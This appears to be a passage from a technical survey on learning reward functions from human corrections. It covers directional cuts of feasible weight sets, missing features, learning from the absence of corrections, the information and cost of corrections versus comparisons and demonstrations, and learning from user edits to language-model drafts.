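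Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour provides corrections of this kind, using recordings of 16 students who each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list, then compared the two lists using relevance rankings from five human assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks remained informative when the experimenters had secretly reversed the top ten results or swapped the first two.

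A learner can have low regret without having identified the reward. After a single push, the delivery robot had a carpet penalty of 42 seconds per metre and took the corner route. The true penalty is 60, but any penalty between 24 and 72 leads to the same route. Regret is now zero, so nobody has reason to push the robot again, and the weights don't change. The error can appear only when the robot has a different set of routes to choose from, as when it left the building with no carpet, and people can correct it only after the robot has set off on a bad route.

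Jin and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation. They applied the update rule to an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to swing upright, and generated corrections from known weights. With medium-sized corrections, the regret and the error in the pendulum's path fell to zero while the weights settled on the wrong values. Corrections 25% larger made learning unstable after about 30 rounds, which they attribute to over-correction. Corrections 20% smaller than the medium ones avoided this but made learning slow.

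### Cutting the feasible set through its centre

Jin and colleagues' method uses only the direction of each correction, and it aims to find the weights themselves. They describe a cost to minimise, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The learner starts with a box containing all the weights it considers possible. It picks one point in the box as its guess and plans the best path for those weights. A person then pushes the robot in some direction, and the learner discards every set of weights under which a small move in that direction would not have lowered the cost.

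Each correction cuts the feasible set of weights along a boundary that passes through the learner's current guess. The robot's path is already the best one under that guess, so under it a tiny push in any direction neither helps nor harms. The person's push determines the angle of the cut, but the learner controls its position by choosing the guess. A cut through a guess near the edge of the feasible set may remove only a sliver, while a guess near the centre ensures that every cut removes a substantial part.

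Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the feasible set. A known theorem guarantees that any cut through this point leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is now the number of weights. With four weights, at least a quarter of the volume goes each time. The learner stops when the volume falls to that of a small box with sides of 2ε, which takes at most

K = r · log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

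corrections, where R is the largest absolute value that any weight can take in the starting box.

For the pendulum, there are four weights, each starting between 0 and 5, and ε is 0.1. The numerator is 4 × ln 50, or 15.65, and the denominator is −ln 0.75, or 0.288. This gives 54.4, which rounds up to 55 corrections.

If every correction cut the volume exactly in half, 19 corrections would be enough. The starting box has a volume of 5⁴ = 625, about 390,000 times the target of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and 2¹⁹ is about 524,000. Part of the gap comes from the guarantee, which allows for cuts that leave 75% of the volume. The rest arises because the formula allows weights from −5 to 5, which makes the starting box 16 times too large. With the actual box, the same argument gives 45 corrections.

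The bound rises steeply with the number of weights, reaching 1,526 corrections for 20 weights with the same R and ε. If the learner instead guessed the centre of gravity, each correction would leave at most 63% of the volume, regardless of the number of weights. This would lower the bound to 35 corrections for four weights and 171 for 20, but the centre of gravity is much harder to compute. Neither bound is useful in practice for a neural network with billions of parameters.

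Jin and colleagues tested the method on 17 volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college. The volunteers used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm past an obstacle and a simulated drone through a gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with the directional method and five with the earlier update rule, without being told which one was in use.

| Game and method | Successful rounds | Corrections per successful round |
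|---|---|---|
| Arm, direction only | 98% | 3.7 |
| Arm, direction and size | 80% | 11.2 |
| Drone, direction only | 94% | 3.3 |
| Drone, direction and size | 82% | 12.2 |

All four differences between the methods were statistically significant. The comparison may favor the directional method, because the update rule had to infer the size of a correction from how long a person held down a key. A person moving a real arm by hand can control the distance much more finely. In a separate test, a newcomer used three corrections to teach a real drone to fly through a gate, but the test involved only one person and one run.

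The volunteers needed far fewer corrections than the theory allows because they stopped once the robot succeeded. In one round that Jin and colleagues describe, the arm got past the obstacle after three corrections, with two of its five weights still at their starting values. The volunteers had taught the robot a satisfactory path but left much of its reward function undetermined.

Because the method discards weights permanently, one push in the wrong direction can eliminate the true ones. Jin and colleagues allow for this by averaging several pushes before each cut, which helps if the errors tend to cancel out. Averaging does not help if the person's aims change. If someone steers the drone left of a pillar on one flight and right of it on the next, there may be no weights that fit both corrections.

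### Whether a small volume means a small error

Jin and colleagues suggest that ε indicates how far the learned weights are from the true ones, but this holds only if the final feasible set is about equally wide in every direction. A box with the pendulum's target volume of 0.0016 could measure 0.2 on each side, which would put every weight within 0.1 of the centre. It could also be 5 units long and about 0.07 wide in the other three directions, in which case one weight could be wrong by 2.5, or 25 times ε.

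Long, thin sets like this arise when corrections all concern the same thing. In the building with no carpet, every cut narrows the range for w1 and none narrows the range for w2, yet the volume still falls towards zero at the expected rate. Jin and colleagues did recover the true weights for their simulated pendulum, but the corrections came at random moments in the swing, which probably helped them to cut in many directions. A person with one persistent complaint won't provide that variety. A designer could guard against this by measuring the feasible set's width in each direction instead of its volume.

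In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use volume to get a sound guarantee for an easier goal, which is to find weights that satisfy the person. Their robot learns a safety constraint, a limit on what it may do, from directional corrections. They assume that the person would be satisfied with any weights in a region large enough to contain a ball of a certain radius. Every valid correction leaves the ball inside the feasible set, so the set can't become smaller than the ball. Since each correction also shrinks the set by a guaranteed factor, the corrections must eventually end, which happens only when the person is satisfied. In 50 simulated runs with a pendulum and two unknown weights, the robot needed about 12 corrections on average.

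This guarantees acceptable behaviour without identifying a unique set of weights. The designer must still guess the size of the ball, and every correction must be consistent with all the weights inside it.

### Corrections that no candidate reward explains

So far, the true reward has always been among the candidates. Now suppose the delivery robot is on the corner route, and a person sees wet paint beside it, but the robot has no feature for paint. The person pushes the robot further across the carpet, onto a path that crosses 4 metres and saves only 2 minutes, which makes it both slower and muddier than the corner route. If every candidate reward treats saving time as good and crossing carpet as bad, none of them explains the push. Without that restriction, the robot can explain the push by concluding that crossing a metre of carpet is worth at least 30 seconds of delay.

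Bobu and colleagues developed a method for detecting such cases. According to Ngui and colleagues, the robot checks how well its known features explain what the person did. Jin and colleagues add that an early version of the method estimates a rationality coefficient, β, for the corrections while it learns the reward. When β is close to zero, every push is about equally likely under every candidate reward, so an inexplicable push hardly changes the weights. This protects the robot from learning that carpets are good. However, a low β nominally means that the person is choosing almost at random, whereas the person with the wet paint had a good reason. A designer who sees a low β should therefore consider whether a feature is missing before blaming the labeller.

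Without such a check, more feedback can make the learner worse. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated 500 people teaching a robot arm. The people cared to different degrees about the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. A method given all three features did well. When Mehta and Losey removed one feature, the method got worse with more answers because it attributed every choice to the remaining two.

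They also tested corrections, using ten simulated people who each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. In one task, the arm had to reach a goal without passing over a laptop, but the robot had a feature only for its distance from the goal. The coactive method treated each correction as information about the goal.

Mehta and Losey's method uses no predefined features. They train a neural network to score each correction above the piece of the path it replaced and above small random variations of the correction. This is a local version of the assumption that people choose the best available push. With one feature missing, their method beat the coactive method on two of three tasks, with no significant difference on the third. When the robot had all the relevant features, the feature-based methods did as well or better. Predefined features are therefore valuable if they are complete, but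 the corrections may not reveal whether they are.

Another option is to ask the person to teach the missing feature. In an approach that Ngui and colleagues build on, the person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along that path. It can still be unclear which object the feature depends on. When Ngui and colleagues placed a cup next to the laptop, none of the models they tested could learn from the robot's movements that only the laptop mattered.

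Their remedy is to keep the robot's path fixed and let the person move the objects. If moving the laptop away makes the path acceptable, the laptop must have been the problem, since nothing else changed. From these edits, one of their models learned roughly the right feature, while others marked too wide an area as bad or failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so it is not yet known how easily other people would get used to teaching this way.

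Xie and colleagues' method also checks for another kind of failure, in which the acceptable weights lie outside the starting box. They prove that the feasible set then shrinks towards the edge of the box, because the corrections keep moving the guess towards weights it cannot reach. If the final guess is very close to an edge, the algorithm reports that the box was probably wrong. In their example, one of the true weights was 1 but the box only went up to 0.8, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

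This check would not reliably catch the wet paint. The proof assumes that some weights outside the box would explain the corrections, but if the cause is a missing feature, no such weights may exist. People may push the robot towards the carpet on days when the paint is wet and away from it on other days. The cuts then come from both sides and can converge on a point in the middle of the box, where the check detects no problem.

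### When nobody corrects

A robot spends most of its time uncorrected, so learning from the absence of corrections would be useful too. In Jeon and colleagues' model of the stop button, not pressing the button is also a choice, but it reveals little. If, as before, parking the robot causes a ten-minute delay, a person who lets it drive straight across the carpet shows only that avoiding a metre of carpet is worth at most 140 seconds.

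The learner can infer more from silence when the person could have made a small adjustment, provided it accounts for the effort involved. Losey and colleagues' reward function penalises the force a person applies, so a push makes sense only if the improvement outweighs the effort. Suppose the robot takes the 3-metre route and nobody intervenes. If pushing took no effort, the learner could conclude that the corner route would not have been an improvement, so avoiding a metre is worth at most 24 seconds of delay. If a push is as unwelcome as a 30-second delay, the limit rises to 54 seconds. A learner that ignores effort will set this limit too low and may underestimate how much people care about their carpets.

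Xie and colleagues also use the robot's motion before a correction as evidence. They assume that people intervene while the robot is still within the limits those people consider safe, because correcting a car after it has crashed is pointless. Each correction therefore rules out weights that conflict with the direction of the push, as well as weights under which the robot's plan at that moment was already unsafe. More generally, they treat all motion before an emergency stop as safe. If the person reacts late, the robot will learn that dangerous motion is acceptable.

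Jin and colleagues' method draws no conclusion when a person makes no correction, and Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest discarding some of these cases. In their search study, the reordered list was no better or worse than the original for about 30% of queries. In most of these, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the list had not changed. Someone who clicks nothing may have read the answer on the results page or may have given up.

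The absence of a correction is also weak evidence when the person may not be watching. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two candidate rewards. Its route is bad under one and good under the other, and an observer would correct a bad route 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If someone is certainly watching, one uncorrected run raises the probability that the route is good from 50% to 90%. If there is only a 20% chance that anyone is watching, it rises to 54%.

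Ten uncorrected runs would raise the belief to 86% if each run had an independent chance of being watched. But if the same person watches either all ten runs or none of them, the belief reaches only 52%, because the lack of corrections is then mostly evidence that nobody was watching.

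## Corrections compared with other feedback, by information and by cost

A single push was enough to put the delivery robot on the right route, which suggests that corrections might be the cheapest way to learn a reward function. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A correction carries more information than a yes-or-no answer.
2. A correction takes less effort than a demonstration.
3. A correction falls where the system is wrong, so nobody spends time on what it already does well.
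4. The person notices the error.

The cost of feedback can mean the number of queries (requests for feedback), the time people spend, their mental effort, or the harm done before somebody corrects the system. Shoving a robot off the carpet takes a second and little thought, but it happens only once the robot's dirty wheels are on the carpet. Comparing two simulated routes keeps the carpet clean, but someone has to watch both.

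### Bits per answer and bits per second

Information gain is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward, measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write it as the difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

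H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and E for an average over the reward functions the learner is considering. H(answer) is high when the learner can't predict what the person will choose. The subtracted term is the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the reward function, because the person makes mistakes and can be undecided. The best questions are therefore those the person can answer easily but whose answers the learner finds hard to predict.

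Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, with any speed from 20 to 30 mph equally likely to be the right one. Asking whether someone prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph splits the possible speeds in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart, so the answer would give almost no information. An older method, volume removal, doesn't account for this. It scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to remove from the candidate rewards, before the learner rescales what is left. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself gets the best possible score under that method, although the answer reveals nothing.

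We can compare a correction with a comparison by calculating how much information each carries. Suppose a person picks the better of two routes 90% of the time, and the learner initially considers either answer equally likely. The answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.47 bits come from the person's mistakes, so the comparison carries 0.53 bits of information.

Suppose the person can push the robot in any of eight directions, each equally likely to be the right one as far as the learner knows. The push has an entropy of 3 bits. If the person gets the direction right 70% of the time and their errors spread evenly over the other seven, mistakes account for 1.72 bits, which leaves 1.28 bits of information about the right direction. This is 2.4 times as much information as the comparison gives. If a comparison takes 5 seconds, a correction gives more information per second only if it takes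 less than about 12 seconds.

This break-even time depends heavily on the assumptions about the push.

| Assumption about the push | Information | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, errors spread evenly | 1.28 bits | 12 seconds |
| Right 70% of the time, errors only in the two neighbouring directions | 1.82 bits | 17 seconds |
| Right 50% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.60 bits | 6 seconds |
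| As in the top row, but the learner has narrowed the right direction down to two | 0.51 bits | 5 seconds |

Corrections that are slightly off are more useful than those that are far off because they still point roughly the right way. When only two directions remain possible, there is at most one bit left to learn, and a comparison between the two carries slightly more information than a push. A correction is therefore most likely to carry more information than a yes-or-no answer early in learning, when the learner has little idea what people want.

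In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a similar trade-off using measured human response times. The task was to learn which words people consider positive or negative. Each query was to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or to rank four words and mark where the positive ones end. They timed people recruited online on each kind of query, but simulated the answers used for learning by sampling from existing human ratings.

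| Query | Possible answers | Seconds per query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 8 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four | 120 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Each total time is the product of the two columns before it. Rankings needed the fewest queries, but picking one of four took the least time. Picking and labelling a word has eight possible answers, like the push in the invented example. It took about one and a half times as long as a label but reduced the number of queries by 64%. This supports the idea that richer answers can save time overall even when each one takes longer, though choosing a word from a list is a different activity from correcting a robot.

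### How much of the feasible set each query removes

Larian and colleagues compared corrections with other feedback by measuring how much of the feasible set remains after a given number of queries. They used a small grid world with two reward weights and a simulated teacher who never errs. For each kind of feedback, they drew random queries, derived the inequalities implied by the answers, and calculated the share of possible weights that satisfied them all.

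With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and stop signals. The order stayed the same when Larian and colleagues repeated the test with budgets from one query to 20, averaging over 100 random samples each time. A single demonstration narrowed the feasible set to a thin wedge, because it shows that the teacher's action was the best available at every point along the route. Comparisons left a much larger set at first but nearly matched demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries. With corrections and stop signals, the set stopped shrinking much while it was still large, because repeated queries kept producing similar inequalities.

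With unlimited feedback, comparisons were the most informative, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stop signals. Comparisons came first because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while demonstrations show only which trajectories are best.

The six delivery routes from the previous section illustrate the difference. Suppose avoiding a metre of carpet is worth 60 seconds, so the corner route is best. However many times people demonstrate that route, the robot can conclude only that the value is between 24 and 72 seconds. If people compare every pair of routes without error, the range narrows to 55.5–68 seconds. The lower limit comes from preferring the usual way round to the 4-metre route, and the upper limit from preferring the 3-metre route to the usual way round. Neither comparison involves the best route, so no demonstration would reveal these preferences.

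Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons are the most informative kind of feedback. Every inequality that a demonstration, correction or stop signal can produce can also be produced by some comparison. The set of feasible reward functions left after all possible comparisons therefore lies inside the set left by any other kind of feedback. The proof assumes that at least one comparison adds new information, which makes the set strictly smaller. The ranking of the other three comes from a single grid world.

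Comparisons can give more information than corrections because they can compare trajectories with different starting points, while a corrected path starts where the original did. If every delivery starts in the mail room, this advantage disappears, and unlimited corrections also narrow the range to 55.5–68 seconds. But the robot would have to drive the bad routes before anyone could correct them, and it stops driving them once it has learned to take the corner.

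### If a correction counts for more than one inequality

Larian and colleagues count each correction as one inequality, which is the simplest way to interpret a push. This puts corrections at a disadvantage against demonstrations, because each demonstration produces many inequalities.

The richer reading assumes that the person chose the best available push. Under that assumption, a push from the straight route to the corner gives the same range as a demonstration of the corner, 24 to 72 seconds. A correction could therefore be about as useful as a demonstration when the budget is tight, and more useful than a comparison.

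A correction could also reveal something a demonstration cannot. Suppose furniture blocks some of the pushes, so the person can move the robot only onto the usual way round, the 4-metre route or the straight route. If a metre is worth 60 seconds to them, they will choose the usual way round, which shows that they value a metre at 55.5 seconds or more. A demonstration of the corner route shows only that the value is above 24 seconds.

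These gains depend on the designer knowing which pushes were available and on people choosing the best one. A single over-correction can rule out the true reward. Larian and colleagues' ranking is therefore a fair measure of corrections for a cautious learner, but it may underrate corrections for a learner with a reliable model of how people push.

The result also depends on random queries. The directional method described earlier guarantees that every correction removes a substantial part of the feasible set, but Larian and colleagues' random corrections had no such guarantee.

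### Ten thousand corrections

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared corrections with other feedback on a much larger scale, using neural network reward models. The researchers simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six where a simulated body has to move, one with a robot arm, and three with highway driving. Each environment had datasets of 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, sampled from agents at different stages of training. For descriptions, one of the six kinds, the simulated teacher scored 10,000 clusters of similar situations and actions instead of whole segments.

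Metz and colleagues produced corrections by having an expert agent start from the same state as the original segment and try to do better. They kept a correction only if it earned more true reward than the original, and they trained the reward model to score it higher. For demonstrations, they reused the expert's segments and trained the model to score them above random behaviour.

In the movement environments, reward models trained on ratings, comparisons or descriptions usually correlated strongly with the true reward on new data. Models trained on corrections or demonstrations correlated least. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the expert, because corrections and demonstrations depend on what the expert did, while the other kinds of feedback come directly from the true reward. A model can fit corrections or demonstrations by giving high scores to whatever experts usually do, including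 habits that earn no reward.

In an early trial with a simulated running robot, the reward model trained on corrections performed worst of five. Averaging two reward models worked better than using either alone, as long as neither was trained on corrections.

This is evidence against the premise that a correction carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. Each correction gave the reward model one preferred segment and one rejected segment, as a comparison did. Corrections always paired ordinary behaviour with expert behaviour, while comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good. The training method also discarded anything an expert's choice might reveal about the alternatives the expert didn't choose.

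A reward model that correlates poorly with the true reward can still train a capable agent. In the simulated humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance despite low correlations, particularly with demonstrations. Metz and colleagues found little relation overall between correlation and performance. Small label errors sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, perhaps because the errors stopped the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar segments. Corrections may therefore be better for teaching a task than for identifying a reward function. The experiments with single robots showed the same pattern.

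Metz and colleagues did not measure how much effort people would need to give any of this feedback. Their expert redid up to 50 steps for every correction, which would be about as much work for a person as giving a demonstration. A quick nudge would take less effort, but the learner would have to infer the rest of the path.

### What the feedback costs people

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured how different kinds of feedback affect the people giving them, using 144 participants recruited online. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags, and the other half on captions for photographs. Everyone answered five questions in each of four formats. For the spacecraft, the formats were flying it with the keyboard, giving a video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two videos, and marking the best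 part of a video with a slider.

The researchers recorded how long each answer took and asked people how much mental effort each format required. They also measured how quickly participants pressed a key when a circle on the screen turned pink, because people usually react more slowly when their main task is demanding.

Marking the best part took the longest in both tasks, and people rated it the hardest and most frustrating. Demonstrations were among the easiest. In the spacecraft task, choosing between two videos took significantly longer than flying the spacecraft, and people preferred flying to every other format. In the caption task, they preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

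These results are evidence against the assumption that people find it easier to judge behaviour than to produce it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts when they demonstrate a task. For example, someone landing a spacecraft does not consider every possible flight path first.

The circle test gave different results. In the spacecraft task, people reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking the best part, although they rated that format hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer answers gave people more chances to respond to the circle, which could have affected the reaction times. This makes it less certain how demanding each format was, but does not affect the measurements of how long each took.

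Koppol and colleagues group corrections with marking the best part of a trajectory, because both require the person to find the part that matters. But nobody in their study made a correction, and dragging two ends of a slider to mark good behaviour may be much harder than pushing a robot away from a laptop. So we can't tell from the study whether corrections take less effort than demonstrations.

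The answer probably depends on the equipment. The spacecraft had four controls, and a beginner could fly it. Bıyık and colleagues point out that people often struggle to operate robot arms with many joints. Someone who can't guide such an arm through a whole task might still be able to push it away from a mistake. People may also demonstrate something other than what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A passenger would convey that preference better by telling the car to slow down than by demonstrating how to drive.

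### Demonstrations first, then questions

A designer can use more than one kind of feedback during training. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot chooses the comparisons, and it can choose better ones after seeing a demonstration. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, because the robot has no control over what the person shows.

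Suppose the robot's prior for the value of avoiding a metre of carpet is uniform from 0 to 120 seconds. If the person judges without error, the best first comparison is between the usual way round and the 4-metre route, which splits the range at 55.5 seconds. If the person has already demonstrated the corner, the range is 24 to 72 seconds, and a better comparison is between the 1-metre and 3-metre routes, which provides 1 bit because it splits the range in half, at 48 seconds. Comparing the usual way round with the 4-metre route would then provide only 0.93 bits.

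The proof is straightforward for a single comparison. For a series, it requires the robot's questions to be at least as informative together as any other set. But the robot picks them one at a time, and the best first question may not be the start of the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that picking questions this way doesn't guarantee near-optimal information gain. In simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, their approach learned rewards more efficiently than the alternatives.

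*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the robot choose the kind of feedback as well as the question. Before each query, the algorithm samples plausible reward weights and estimates the information gain from a demonstration, and from the best available correction, comparison and yes-or-no question. It then divides each estimate by the logarithm of that feedback's cost and requests the feedback with the highest score.

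The researchers tested it on four simulated problems, with 20 queries each and a teacher who always gave the right answer. When all feedback cost the same, the algorithm requested a demonstration first in three of the problems, then switched almost entirely to comparisons. It relied on corrections only in the problem where demonstrations were unavailable, requesting 14 to 18 before switching to comparisons. This fits the invented example, in which a push carried more information than a comparison only while many directions were still possible.

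On average, the algorithm learned more accurate rewards than methods that used only one kind of feedback or always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same situation, because repeated demonstrations were then nearly identical.

When the types of feedback had different costs, the algorithm asked more yes-or-no questions because they had the lowest cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no answer, and describe these figures as an example. Koppol and colleagues' measurements suggest a different order for tasks like landing the spacecraft, where a demonstration took less time than a comparison.

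How an algorithm weighs cost against information can matter as much as the costs themselves. Suppose the correction in the invented example takes 15 seconds and the comparison takes 5. Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost from the information, so the table converts seconds to bits at an assumed rate of 0.05 bits per second.

| Rule | Comparison | Correction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits divided by seconds (Martín-Urcelay and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.09 | Comparison |
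| Bits divided by the logarithm of seconds (Fitzgerald and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.47 | Correction |
| Bits minus 0.05 × seconds (Bıyık and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.53 | Correction |

Dividing information by seconds is the natural rule for learning as much as possible in a fixed amount of someone's time. In one minute, a person could answer 12 comparisons for up to 6.4 bits or make four corrections for up to 5.1. Subtracting the cost from the information instead gives the designer a reason to stop. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when questions are picked one at a time, the robot should stop asking when even the best question costs more than its information is worth. The designer still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each second, and above about 0.075 the table's bottom row would also favour the comparison.

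Dividing by the logarithm of the cost is harder to justify because the choice of feedback then depends on the units. If a correction has a cost of 15 and a comparison has a cost of 10, the correction must provide 18% more information to be chosen. If those costs were in minutes and the designer converted them to seconds, it would need to provide only 6% more.

The simulated teacher never made mistakes, but Fitzgerald and colleagues expect mistakes to affect each kind of feedback differently. A clumsy demonstration may still complete the task, whereas a wrong yes-or-no answer conveys the opposite of what the person meant. The best kind of feedback therefore also depends on how reliably people give it, which is a question for the discussion of the rationality coefficient.

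### Whether corrections fall in the right place

Stop signals provide the best support for the premise that corrections fall where the system is wrong. Larian and colleagues used a task where a robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. The true reward had a weight of −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. They generated 50 layouts, kept ten out of training to test how well the learned rewards worked, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

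When the queries were spread evenly over the training layouts, stop signals led to lower regret than comparisons, although stop signals had narrowed the feasible set least in the small grid world. The simulated teacher usually stopped the robot when it was about to enter lava, so the signals gave information about the lava weight, which mattered most. Two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch, so most comparisons gave no information about that weight. Corrections also did relatively well because they steered the robot towards the goal.

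This advantage depends on the comparisons being random. When Larian and colleagues' algorithm chose the layouts and queries, the learned rewards had almost no regret on the held-out layouts with any of the four kinds of feedback. Stop signals then needed the most training layouts, an average of 12, compared with 7.5 for comparisons, 6.9 for corrections and 5.5 for demonstrations. In one of the experiments, the average regret across all 50 layouts was 0.188 for stop signals and zero for the rest.

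Corrections can only concern situations the system has already encountered, and a system can be uncertain about the reward without making a mistake in any of them. In the building with no carpet, the robot behaved perfectly, so nobody would have corrected it. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can collect feedback about carpets before it encounters one, provided it can show people routes from other buildings.

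### Watching for errors, and paying for them

The experiments in this section do not test whether people notice errors. The simulated teachers had access to the true reward or to an expert trained on it. Koppol and colleagues' participants had to respond to every video and knew they were meant to judge each one, whereas someone supervising a robot has to keep watching even while it does nothing wrong.

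The time counted for each correction should include the time spent watching for a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot makes one mistake every two minutes, and the push takes 6 seconds. If a person has to watch the robot, each correction takes 126 seconds and provides about 0.01 bits per second. Comparisons provide 0.11 bits per second, about ten times as much. If the person misses half the mistakes, they have to watch for four minutes per correction, and comparisons become 20 times as efficient. The gap also widens as the robot improves, because the person has to watch for longer between mistakes.

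Corrections can also come after the robot has already done damage. By the time someone pushes it off the carpet, it may have muddied two metres. If cleaning takes a minute per metre, that adds two minutes to a push that took 6 seconds. In the lava task, a stop signal is valuable because it comes just before a disaster, but a teacher who reacts a step too late loses the robot. Demonstrations do not require the system to make a mistake first, and people can compare bad trajectories in simulation, where nothing gets damaged.

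Corrections take no extra effort when people would have made them anyway. An office worker who walks past and nudges the robot off the carpet does so to protect the carpet. The students in Shivaswamy and Joachims' search study clicked on results because they wanted answers, so improving the rankings took no extra time. In such cases, even an inequality that rules out little is worth having, though the learner cannot choose which mistakes people correct.

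## User edits to language-model text

When someone asks a language model to draft an email and fixes the draft before sending it, they correct the model without setting out to teach it. The developer pays little more than the cost of storing the draft and the edited version, whereas labellers who compare answers need paying and their work needs checking. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, add that people who edit for their own purposes have a stake in the result, so their edits should be of reasonable quality.

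A Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages found that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save, as Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

### What an edit log leaves out

A log of edits contains only the drafts people chose to work on and the faults they chose to fix. Some users discard the draft instead of editing it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians started from a blank page for 42% of 919 replies. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only a quarter of all replies. A log that omits replies written from scratch probably omits many of the worst drafts.

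Other users accept flawed drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed the errors in each, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Together, these figures imply that at least a fifth of the physicians who saw a flawed draft edited it but left the error in.

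The faults that people fix are also an unrepresentative sample of the faults in a text. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something missing. Programmers often accept suggested code and put off checking it, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), so initial acceptance is weak evidence that the code is right.

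### Three ways to learn from one edit

Misra and colleagues describe three things a learner can do with an edit:

- Imitation: it can treat the final text as a model answer and train the language model to reproduce it.
- Preference: it can assume only that the person prefers the final text to the draft. This is the assumption behind coactive learning. Misra and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to Bradley–Terry choices without a separate reward model.
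- Cost: it can measure the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. It then trains the model to write drafts that need less editing.

These methods handle gaps in the log differently. Suppose a draft email has a stiff greeting and the wrong meeting date.

| What the user does | Imitation | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
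| Fixes the greeting, misses the date | The wrong date belongs in the answer | No evidence about the date, which is in both texts | The draft was nearly perfect |
| Sends the draft unchanged | The draft is a model answer | No evidence | The draft was perfect |
| Writes a new email outside the log | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The preference method is the most cautious of the three, since it draws no conclusion from what the user left alone.

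### The balance equation

To justify learning preferences from edits, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user with task x turns draft y into y′, and let c(x, y) be the average edit distance for draft y. The ideal policy π* keeps edit costs low without straying too far from the original model, π_ref:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−β · c(x, y))

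Here β plays the part of the rationality coefficient. (Misra and colleagues use the same letter for its inverse.) Their assumption about users is the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Users turn y into y′ more often than they turn y′ into y, by exactly the factor by which the ideal policy favours y′.

Suppose a model can write a formal or a friendly version of an email, and writes the formal one 80% of the time. Users turn 40% of the formal emails into the friendly version and 5% of the friendly emails into the formal one. The first rate is eight times the second, so the ideal policy writes the friendly version eight times as often as the formal one.

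The same pair of texts can enter the log in two ways. A user changes formal to friendly in 32% of all cases (0.8 × 0.4) and friendly to formal in 1% (0.2 × 0.05). When the pair appears, the friendly version is therefore the edited one 97% of the time. The general formula, leaving out x, is

P(y′ over y) = π_ref(y) · q(y′ | y) / [π_ref(y) · q(y′ | y) + π_ref(y′) · q(y | y′)]

The balance equation allows us to replace q(y′ | y) with π*(y′) and q(y | y′) with π*(y). Dividing top and bottom by π_ref(y) · π_ref(y′) then leaves only the exponentials from the ideal policy:

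P(y′ over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (c(y) − c(y′))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, where a text's reward is the negative of its expected edit cost. In the example, odds of 32 to 1 imply that β times the difference in expected edit cost is ln 32, or about 3.5.

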